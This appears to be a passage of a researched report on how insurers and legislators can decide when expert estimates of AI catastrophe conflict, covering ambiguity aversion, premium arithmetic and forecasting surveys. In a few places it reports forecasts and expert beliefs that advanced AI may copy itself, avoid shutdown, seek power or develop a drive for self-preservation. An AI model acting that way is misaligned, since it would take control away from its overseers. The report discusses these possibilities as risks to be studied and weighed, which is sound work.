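# How conflicting expert estimates of AI catastrophe shape regulators' and insurers' decisions

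## The decisions to be made and the kinds of uncertainty behind them

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) put the chance that it will cause a catastrophe anywhere from close to zero to close to certainty. Insurers cannot wait for them to agree before deciding whether to cover harm done by AI systems, and at what price, and governments cannot wait before deciding what to require of the companies that build the systems. Economists and psychologists have studied since the middle of the twentieth century how people choose without reliable odds, and several of their experiments tested professional insurers.

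In 2023, after eight weeks of discussion with each other, two groups of experts gave median estimates of 20% and 0.12% for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The higher estimate is more than 160 times the lower. A legislator drafting an AI safety bill has to care about the catastrophe itself. An underwriter, who decides which customers an insurance company accepts and on what terms, can use the figures only as a hint about how often AI might cause smaller disasters, because no insurer would be around to pay claims after an extinction.

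The underwriter can price the cover, limit how much the policy pays, write an exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy) or decline the customer. A reinsurer, which insures insurers, has the same options when it covers the underwriter's company, and its choices bind the underwriter. If no reinsurer will accept AI losses, an insurer that covers them has to bear them all alone. Each US state also has an insurance commissioner, or similarly titled official, who reviews policy wording and many prices and checks that insurers hold enough money to pay their claims.

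A legislature can require AI developers to run tests, report accidents or buy insurance. It can also restrict some uses of AI, fund research or a public guarantee for very large losses, or wait. An agency then writes and enforces the detailed rules, within the powers the legislature gave it.

### Risk and ambiguity

Economists who study decisions use "risk" more narrowly than in everyday speech, for uncertainty in which people know the probability of a loss or agree on it. They use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probability itself. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gave the classic demonstration that people treat the two differently.

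Ellsberg imagined two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion unknown to the player. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. The player bets on a colour and wins $100 for drawing a ball of that colour. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn. But when Ellsberg asked them to choose an urn for a bet on red, most chose Urn II, and most chose it again for a bet on black.

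No set of probabilities fits those answers. A player who prefers Urn II for red must think red is less than 50% likely in Urn I. If the same player also prefers Urn II for black, they must think black is less than 50% likely there too. But the two probabilities must add up to 100%, because every ball in the urn is either red or black.

Ellsberg put this thought experiment to colleagues and gave them time to reconsider. Some, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, answered consistently. A small minority preferred the unknown urn. Others saw the contradiction and kept their choices anyway, among them L. J. Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice those answers violate. After seeing a sample of two or four balls from Urn I, half of them red, players were somewhat less reluctant to use it but would still pay much less to draw from it than from Urn II.

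Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Ellsberg attributed it to the quality of people's information, meaning its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". Unanimity matters most for AI, because ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful if its sources contradict one another. Ellsberg listed the results of research and development among the things likely to look ambiguous. He also thought that many people respond cautiously, acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates imply, though without expecting the worst. In insurance, this aversion appears as a lower price for covering a loss whose probability is known.

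Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake is still unsettled. Followers of Savage think it is, because it leads people to make choices that no consistent beliefs could explain. Ellsberg thought that if people persisted in it after careful reflection, their choices should be taken seriously.

### Vague advisers and clashing advisers

The urn is ambiguous because nobody has counted the balls. The underwriter and the legislator face a different kind of uncertainty, because both groups of experts gave them a number. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes the two situations with the example of two advisers who estimate the chance that a major hurricane will hit New Orleans again within 50 years.

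If both advisers say the probability is 50%, the client faces risk. If both give the same range, 25% to 75%, the client faces imprecise ambiguity. If they give different precise figures, one 25% and the other 75%, the client faces conflict ambiguity. A client who took the midpoint would arrive at 50% and act the same way in all three cases.

Two advisers who estimate 25% and 75% may need to be treated differently from two who agree on a range of 25% to 75%. The shared range allows for a true figure of 50%, but in the conflict neither adviser believes the figure is 50%, and at least one of them is wrong. The client may therefore start to doubt the advisers' competence, whereas a shared vague answer would only have suggested that the question was hard. The client may also be able to act on a conflict, for example by checking which adviser has the better record. Conflict aversion is the preference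 for an agreed vague estimate over precise estimates that clash.

The strength of that preference seems to depend on how the choice is presented. In the experiment behind *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025), when participants chose between small certain payments and larger uncertain ones, it made no detectable difference whether the uncertainty came from conflicting information or from a range. But when they chose directly between a conflicting lottery and an otherwise identical vague one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. These were money gambles, not insurance contracts, so the result is only suggestive for professionals. An underwriter, for example, might react more strongly to the disagreement over AI when comparing it directly with another danger on which the experts were vague but agreed.

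The estimates of 20% and 0.12% are a case of conflict ambiguity, though a simplified one, because each is the median of a group whose members also disagreed with each other.

### Expected loss, premiums and reinsurance

An insurer converts a probability into money by calculating the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. In an example from Cabantous and colleagues, an insurer covers 1,000 houses, and a serious fire in any of them would lead to a $100,000 claim. If each house has a 1% chance of such a fire each year, the expected annual loss is $1,000 per house.

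The pure premium is the price of cover before the insurer adds its administrative, marketing and capital costs. If the insurer sets it exactly at the expected loss, it collects $1 million a year, enough to pay ten claims. But the number of fires varies, and in a year with 20 the insurer would owe $2 million. It might therefore buy reinsurance that pays whatever part of a year's claims exceeds $1.5 million. In the year with 20 fires, the insurer would then pay $1.5 million and the reinsurer $500,000.

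Now suppose the insurer has two advisers, one who puts the chance of a fire at 0.5% and another who puts it at 2%. The table shows the results for each figure, and for the agreed 1%, assuming the houses catch fire independently.

| Yearly chance of a claim, per house | Expected loss per house | Expected claims from 1,000 houses | Reinsurer's expected payout per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $500 | 5 | about $9 |
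| 1% | $1,000 | 10 | about $10,000 |
| 2% | $2,000 | 20 | about $524,000 |

The advisers' estimates differ by a factor of four, and so do the insurer's expected losses. The reinsurer's expected losses differ by a factor of more than 50,000, because it pays only in bad years, which are very rare if the first adviser is right and normal if the second is. Reinsurers therefore have more reason than anyone else in the insurance chain to worry about which expert to believe. The problem is likely to be worse for AI than for house fires. One faulty model can cause losses for many policyholders at once (a correlated loss), so losses can't be assumed to be independent.

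### Overreaction, freezing and discounting

Disagreement among experts can distort a decision in at least three ways. Overreaction means acting as if catastrophe were more likely than a reasoned combination of the estimates, and the consequences of being wrong, would justify. Freezing means postponing or withdrawing from a decision without stating a condition for returning to it. Discounting means giving the estimates little or no weight because the experts disagree.

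An observer cannot recognise any of these distortions from the action alone. *Ambiguity and insurance* (Dietz and Walker, 2016) reviews evidence that insurers raise premiums, limit cover or refuse it when probabilities are ambiguous. Any of those responses may be sound. To call one a distortion, an observer must state the standard for a sound response.

Dietz and Walker offer one for prices. An insurer has to hold capital, money in reserve for bad years, and capital has a cost because investors could earn a return on it elsewhere. A competitive premium is then

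p = L + y × (Z₂ − Z₁)

where L is the expected loss on the new contract (with administrative costs), Z₁ is the capital that the insurer needed before it sold the contract, Z₂ is the capital that it needs afterwards, and y is the yearly cost of each dollar of capital. Ambiguity enters through Z. The insurer takes the highest and the lowest estimate of the chance that losses will exceed its capital, gives the highest a weight α and the lowest a weight 1 − α, and holds enough capital to keep the weighted figure below some limit.

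The 1,000 houses show how much difference this can make. Suppose the limit is one year in 200, the standard in the European Union's insurance rules. If both advisers say 1%, the insurer must hold about $1.9 million. If one says 0.5% and the other 2%, it must hold about $3.2 million to guard fully against the higher figure (α = 1), or $3.1 million with equal weights. If capital costs 10% a year, the additional $1.3 million adds at most $130 to the price of each policy. The simple average of the two estimates is 1.25%, which raises the expected loss per house from $1,000 to $1,250. So the insurer could charge up to $380 more per house than it would under an agreed 1% without overreacting. A price of $5,000 would match a 5% chance of fire, two and a half times the higher estimate, so the insurer would have to justify it on some other ground.

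The standard leaves room for argument. Someone who combined the estimates by their geometric mean, the square root of their product, would get 1% instead of the simple average of 1.25%, and would count $250 of that $380 as a reaction to ambiguity. The insurer also chooses the weight α, the limit on ruin (where regulators do not set it) and sometimes the target return on capital. If it chose these values after setting the price, it could defend a very wide range of prices. The test constrains prices only if the insurer, or whoever is judging it, fixes the values before looking at the price.

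Freezing is easier to detect because it is defined by the lack of any condition for revisiting the decision. An underwriter who excludes AI losses this year but undertakes to review the exclusion once the company has two years of claims data, or once a reinsurer offers terms, is waiting, which may be wise. An underwriter who sets no date or condition for review is freezing. So is a legislator who shelves a bill "until the science is clearer" but cannot say what clearer science would look like.

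A legislator who ignores expert estimates because the experts seem hopelessly divided, and then proceeds with a bill as though the danger did not exist, has in effect adopted a probability of zero. That is lower than the sceptical group's own 0.12%, though ignoring the estimates often looks like modesty. It is reasonable, however, to give an estimate less weight because its author has a poor forecasting record.

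A rough standard for laws is the break-even probability, the chance of disaster at which a rule's expected benefit equals its cost. Suppose the two estimates referred to an AI disaster costing $1 trillion, and a proposed rule would cost $1 billion and remove a tenth of the danger. The break-even probability is then 1%. One group's estimate is well above that and the other's is well below it, so the legislator has to decide whom to believe. If the rule cost $100 million, the break-even probability would be 0.1%. The rule would then be worth passing on either estimate, and the experts' disagreement would no longer be a reason to wait. Legislators may also properly consider more than expected cost, especially when the harm cannot be undone.

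## What experts estimate, and what their numbers refer to

Experts who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe are often answering different questions. "AI catastrophe" can mean anything from fifty deaths in a power failure to human extinction, and a forecast may cover the next five years or the rest of the century. Before deciding whom to believe, a legislator needs to know which event each estimate refers to, how severe it is, by when it would happen, and what conditions the estimate assumes. Those conditions are easy to miss and can change an estimate by a factor of five or more.

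### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the main results of the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

One question was about whether an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems that use AI.

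Because of the "or" in that question, the 62% covers events with very different losses. A rail accident that kills 50 people would meet the threshold, and so would a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage and kills nobody. If compensation came to $10 million per death, the accident would cost $500 million and the cyberattack 200 times as much. An underwriter therefore can't turn the 62% into an expected loss without also assuming the size of the event.

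The institute also asked about a much larger disaster, in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That is over 800 million people. Here the forecasters gave separate answers for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's figures were these:

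| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two experts could agree on every line of this table and still give estimates for 2100 that differ fivefold, because one expects rapid AI progress and the other doesn't.

Some forecasters also gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before one on this scale could happen, although the question did not mention government action. A legislator who cites such a figure as a reason to do nothing makes that assumption less likely to hold. On one possible government measure, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

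Combining the conditional figures into one requires the probability of rapid progress. The panel's first report, in 2025, seemed to provide it. In the original wording, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. Weighting the figures for 2100 by that probability, and treating every other future as slow, gives 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or 3.8%.

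But the institute had asked each expert to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the previous years, not how likely rapid progress was. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal pointed out the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose, in an example adapted from titotal's, that an expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. If this expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, they should answer 36%. An answer of 23% would instead mean that they think rapid progress is only about 4% likely, and the weighted figure for 2100 would fall to 2.3%.

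The institute corrected its wording. It defended asking about votes by saying it can score those answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress "was" rapid. That is a fair reason to include the question, but one superforecaster admitted misreading it and others probably did too, so nobody can now say what probability the 23% represents.

A median also doesn't show how much the members of a group differ. The institute's summary of the ninth survey gives medians without their spread, which is probably wide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that on the panel's earliest questions, which were about technical progress and adoption, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

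### Why one set of figures is so much higher

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of danger from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, in this case three, and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. The experts thought that if companies and governments carried on with their existing practices, 18 of the 24 dangers each had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. These estimates are far higher than those from the institute's 2022 tournament, in which forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

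The four questions explain much of the gap. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the deaths of 10% of humanity. Saeri and colleagues counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, along with harms not measurable in deaths or dollars, such as a global collapse of democracy. They also asked the experts to assume that nobody would take new measures against AI's dangers, which the tournament's organisers did not do.

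Differences in severity don't fully explain the gap between estimates. The 2026 panel's answers imply roughly a 15% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability for a single kind of danger, even though their threshold for deaths was 1 million and their financial threshold was the same. This may be partly because Saeri and colleagues report means and the institute reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%.

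Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not frequencies checked against events. They warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a danger across the 10% line. They also caution against adding up the 18 figures, because the same event could count under several headings.

The experts' comparison between two policies may be more useful to a legislator than their absolute estimates. When they assumed that companies and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and their estimate for reckless competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%. But Saeri and colleagues described the "pragmatic" measures only briefly, so each expert may have imagined a different set of laws.

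### Where forecasters agree and where they don't

The 2022 tournament is older, but it is still the best source for comparing superforecasters and experts on the largest disasters. From June to October of that year, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar gives the medians:

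| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| The same by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| The same by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Some answers were far from these medians, too. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but the standard deviation of their answers was 2.6 percentage points. At least one of them must have answered more than 5%, which is 50,000 times the median.

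The experts' 12% in 2022 and the 2026 panel's 2% and 10% come from different groups of people, so the lower numbers don't show that experts have become less worried. The tournament's figure comes from about 30 AI specialists, while the panel also includes economists and policy researchers, and its members answered under stated scenarios.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the figures of 20% and 0.12% from a follow-up study in April and May 2023. They refer to an even worse event, either extinction or a collapse that leaves the world economy or population at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts recommended by members of the effective altruism movement and staff at Open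 Philanthropy, which funded the study. The 160-fold gap between the groups therefore does not measure how far apart experts typically are, though it does show how far apart informed people can stay.

Neither group's estimate changed much. The concerned group went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to arguments they had heard during the project. Lack of effort does not seem to explain why the changes were so small, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

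The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low reported well-being. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Both groups also gave similar probabilities (90% and 88%) that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

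Together with the 2026 survey, these results suggest that the forecasters are close on events of a size that insurers might cover and far apart on the collapse of civilisation. Odds are used here because comparing percentages directly would exaggerate this pattern, since nobody can give a figure six times as high as 62%. The superforecasters' odds on the 50-death event were 1.4 times the experts'. In 2022, the experts' odds on the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 were about six times the superforecasters'. In 2023, the concerned group's odds on existential catastrophe were about 200 times the sceptics'. The public's estimates fit this pattern less well, since the experts' odds on the 50-death event were three times the public's.

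The comparison mixes different years and different people, and the institute's 2026 summary gives no superforecaster figure for the larger catastrophe. A single survey that asked both groups both questions would be better evidence. Still, the superforecasters were more worried than the experts about the smaller event, so their low catastrophe estimates cannot be due to a general reluctance to believe in harm from AI.

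Forecasts of smaller losses also depend less on how fast AI advances. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The second figure is about 50% higher than the first, whereas the estimates for catastrophe differ fivefold. An insurer can therefore make a rough estimate of cybercrime losses without settling how fast AI will advance.

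### Why experts disagree

Even researchers in the same profession disagree widely. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the largest of its kind at the time, received answers from 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). The median respondent gave about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome (Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). At the extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99% and Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, says effectively zero.

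Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning, and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, agreement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI averaged 1.3 among safety researchers and 2.9 among academics.

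Of all the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas, and Field concludes that explaining basic concepts better would help.

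I would not put much weight on that conclusion.

Only about one person in ten answered the survey. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, where Field was also based. Worry may also lead to knowledge, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about safety. The 2023 project is a stronger test of whether knowledge increases worry. Its sceptics learned the concerned group's arguments well enough to summarise them accurately, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

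The two sides' disagreement in 2023 seems to have come from their starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

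In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. They found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about AI as a threat to human existence. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts.

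LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do at present. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with each new danger, as spam filters did with spam. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible, and that extinction would leave no second chance. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and people's stated reasons may not be their real ones, but the finding is consistent with that of the 2023 adversarial project, which used a quite different method.

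The dispute is mostly about forecasts and causes rather than values, so evidence could settle it, but probably not soon. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that even this answer would close only about 5% of the gap, roughly one percentage point out of more than 20. Questions about near-term economic effects, which come up constantly in public debate, were of little use.

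A legislator who waits for the experts to agree will probably wait past 2030, which in practice means failing to act. Waiting for a particular test result is not failing to act, though sceptics and concerned experts would want different results. Sceptics would respond most to lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while concerned experts would respond most to progress or failure in research on aligning AI with human intentions.

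### From a deadline to a yearly rate

An underwriter who sells one-year policies needs a probability for one year. If the chance of an event is the same every year, and does not depend on what happened in earlier years, the conversion is

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

where P is the probability of at least one event by the deadline, T is the number of years until then and r is the chance in any one year. The panel answered in mid-2026 about the period to the end of 2050, so T is about 24.5. With P at 62%, the chance of getting through the whole period without an event is 38%. The chance of getting through one year is 0.38^(1/24.5), or 96.1%, so the yearly chance of an event is about 3.9%.

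| Group | By the end of 2050 | Yearly chance | Average wait between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 70% | 4.8% | 20 years |
| Experts | 62% | 3.9% | 25 years |
| Public | 35% | 1.7% | 57 years |

A constant rate is a strong assumption. Wider use of AI could push the rate up, and laws passed after an early disaster could bring it down. The panel's answers about timing allow a rough check. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, happens by 2031, and an even chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these chances by the experts' 62%, and treating each date as the end of that year, gives about 3.0% a year through 2031, 4.9% a year from 2032 to 2035 and 3.9% a year after that. A flat 3.9% is therefore a reasonable approximation, though possibly a little high for a policy sold in 2027. These rates are for the whole world, and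 any one insurer would bear only part of the losses.

The same formula shows why the larger catastrophe matters less to an insurer. Even with rapid progress, the median expert's 5% by 2050 comes to about 0.2% a year, or one year in 500. With slow progress, it is about one year in 2,400. An insurer that holds enough capital for all but one year in 200 has a cut-off that a legislator doesn't. It has to plan for the smaller event, but could largely leave the catastrophe out of its capital calculation even if it fully believed the experts.

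### Whether policy can rest on these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, and an engineer can estimate the chance of a reactor failure from a model of how the parts fail. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, and no accepted model of how it would happen. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and expressing it as a percentage makes it look more reliable than it is.

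A good track record does not help much either, because rare events provide little feedback. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.12% to each of a hundred events whose true probability is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and then the forecaster looks excellent despite having underestimated each probability by a factor of about eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their view of the future "AI as normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances explosively. As with the two hurricane advisers, neither side holds the position at the midpoint.

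Hadshar acknowledges that there is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are, or on whether superforecasters or experts make better ones. Because such forecasts can't be checked soon, the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe. Among the AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 3% by 2100, compared with 12% for the whole group, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who talk to each other a lot.

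One good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that discounting the estimates altogether is itself a bet that the probability is zero. Another is that people may agree about what to do while disagreeing about the odds. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing human extinction and how to allocate the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each, even though the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was eight times the superforecasters'.

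The objection is also much weaker for smaller events, which have precedents and will eventually produce a record, though slowly. Ten years without a 50-death or $100 billion event would be 67% likely if the experts' annual rate of 3.9% is right and 84% likely if the public's 1.7% is right, so a decade without one would do little to show which rate is correct. An underwriter can reasonably use these rates as a starting point. The extinction figures seem too unreliable to use in a calculation as though they were measurements, and a legislator would do better to ask whether a rule is worth having at every estimate in the range.

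Some forecasts of AI's abilities can already be checked against results, unlike forecasts of catastrophe. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved it in less than two years.

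The result suits Todd, who argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but the scoring also marks down several of Todd's own forecasts as too slow. Other evidence is more favorable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts of AI benchmark scores with the actual scores. The forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd acknowledges that most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. AI's abilities grew faster than forecast but its economic effects did not, and it isn't obvious whether a forecast of disaster is more like a forecast of abilities or one of economic effects.

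Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to adjust their catastrophe figures upwards. A survey after the 2022 tournament gives some indication of how far. Superforecasters who gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by 2100 raised it to 1% when told to assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070, and the AI experts went from 2% to 6%. Underestimating AI progress might therefore account for a factor of about four in the superforecasters' figure, and the two groups would still be a factor of six apart. The sceptics of 2023 gave a figure of 0.12% even though they already expected AI to outperform humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100.

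## What insurers charge when their experts disagree

An underwriter who accepts the forecasts of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage still has to choose between yearly rates of 1.7%, 3.9% and 4.8%. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked underwriters, reinsurers and actuaries, who calculate what an insurer's policies are likely to cost, to price risks with uncertain probabilities like these. They nearly always charged more when the probability was in doubt. It is much less clear that they charge more when experts disagree than when experts give vague estimates, and some of the extra charge comes from ordinary arithmetic.

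### Actuaries price a warranty

In experiments published in 1989, Robin Hogarth of the University of Chicago and Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School asked people, including professional actuaries, to price insurance as buyers and as sellers. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) summarises the results. When a loss was unlikely, buyers paid more and sellers charged more if its probability was ambiguous. The effect shrank as the loss became likelier, and buyers who faced a very likely loss preferred the ambiguous version. Sellers disliked ambiguity more than buyers did, which can shrink a market because ambiguity then raises sellers' asking prices more than it raises what buyers will pay.

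Hogarth (1988), in *Ambiguity and Competitive Decision Making*, had offered a model that explains the pattern. People start from some estimate, such as an expert's 1%, and then imagine what else the probability could be. There is very little room below 1% and a great deal above it, so the imagined values pull the estimate up. People facing a loss also dwell on the worse values. In the model, someone treats a probability p as if it were

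S = p + θ × (1 − p − p^β)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how ambiguous the probability seems, and a β above 1 means that the person pays more attention to values above the estimate than to values below it. With θ at 0.01 and β at 2, chosen here only for illustration, a person treats 10% as 10.9%, 1% as 2% and 0.1% as 1.1%. The same small doubt adds 9% to the first figure and multiplies the last by eleven. At 90%, the person acts as if the figure were slightly lower. If underwriters think this way, they will add most to the price of the rarest disasters. The expert panel's figure for a catastrophe under rapid AI progress, about 0.2% a year, would become 1.2%.

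For the 1992 study, Hogarth and Kunreuther wrote to all 1,165 North American members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, and 469 sent back usable answers. Half of them had at least 12 years' experience. Each actuary advised a fictional manufacturer on the price of a one-year warranty for a computer component that cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts had tested the component and agreed on the chance of failure. Others read that the test results had confused the experts, who disagreed considerably. These actuaries were given the same probability as their own best estimate, but were told to have little confidence in it. Hogarth and Kunreuther also varied whether the computers failed independently or shared a flaw that would make them all fail together.

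Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, give the median answers for 100,000 computers as dollars of cover per dollar of premium. Converted into prices per computer, they look like this:

| Chance of failure | Expected loss | Separate failures, experts agree | Separate failures, experts disagree | Shared flaw, experts agree | Shared flaw, experts disagree |
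|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

When the estimated chance of failure was 1%, disagreement among experts roughly doubled the price of insuring computers that failed independently and raised it ninefold for computers that shared a flaw. In the shared-flaw case, the median actuary facing that disagreement wanted $1.1 million to cover all 100,000 computers against a 1% chance of a $10 million payout.

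The ninefold increase is uncertain because only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version. Hogarth and Kunreuther's own measure, the average ratio of expected loss to price, fell from 0.60 to 0.20 in the same condition, a threefold change. With 10,000 computers instead of 100,000, the ratio fell only from 0.51 to 0.40. The direction was the same in all twelve comparisons, though.

Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice, a cautious actuary has reason to charge more when experts disagree, if the computers fail independently. Suppose the warranty covers two computers. If two experts agree on a 20% chance of failure, the chance that both computers fail is 4%. If one expert says 10% and the other 30%, an actuary who trusts them equally averages 1% and 9% to get 5%. The expected number of failures is the same, but the worst outcome is more likely. If the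 computers share a flaw, either both fail or neither does, and the chance that both fail is 20% whether or not the experts disagree. The theory therefore gives no reason for a surcharge in that case, but the actuaries added one.

The theory leaves out what economists call the winner's curse, which may have given the actuaries a good reason to charge more for uncertainty. When several insurers estimate an uncertain probability and compete on price, the one with the lowest estimate wins the customers, and it is also the one most likely to have guessed too low. An insurer can protect itself by adding a margin that grows with the uncertainty. This argument suits a competitive market but fits this experiment badly, since the actuaries were advising a manufacturer on its own warranty.

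The actuaries' notes suggest they were mostly using rules of thumb. Seventy explained their reasoning, and nearly all began from the expected loss. Twenty stopped there, 30 gave a higher price without explaining how they reached it, 15 multiplied by a factor of their own, and five added a margin based on how widely losses might vary. One multiplied by 100/70 when the chance of loss was 1% and by 100/80 when it was 65%. The actuarial literature that Hogarth and Kunreuther reviewed recommended such factors but gave little guidance on how to set them, and Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) describe actuaries and underwriters as still relying on simple rules of thumb. An insurer that can't explain how it chose its factor will struggle to show that it isn't overreacting.

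Six actuaries refused to insure, though the form did not offer refusal as an option. All six had received a version in which experts disagreed, and for five of them that version also included the shared flaw.

### Underwriters and reinsurers

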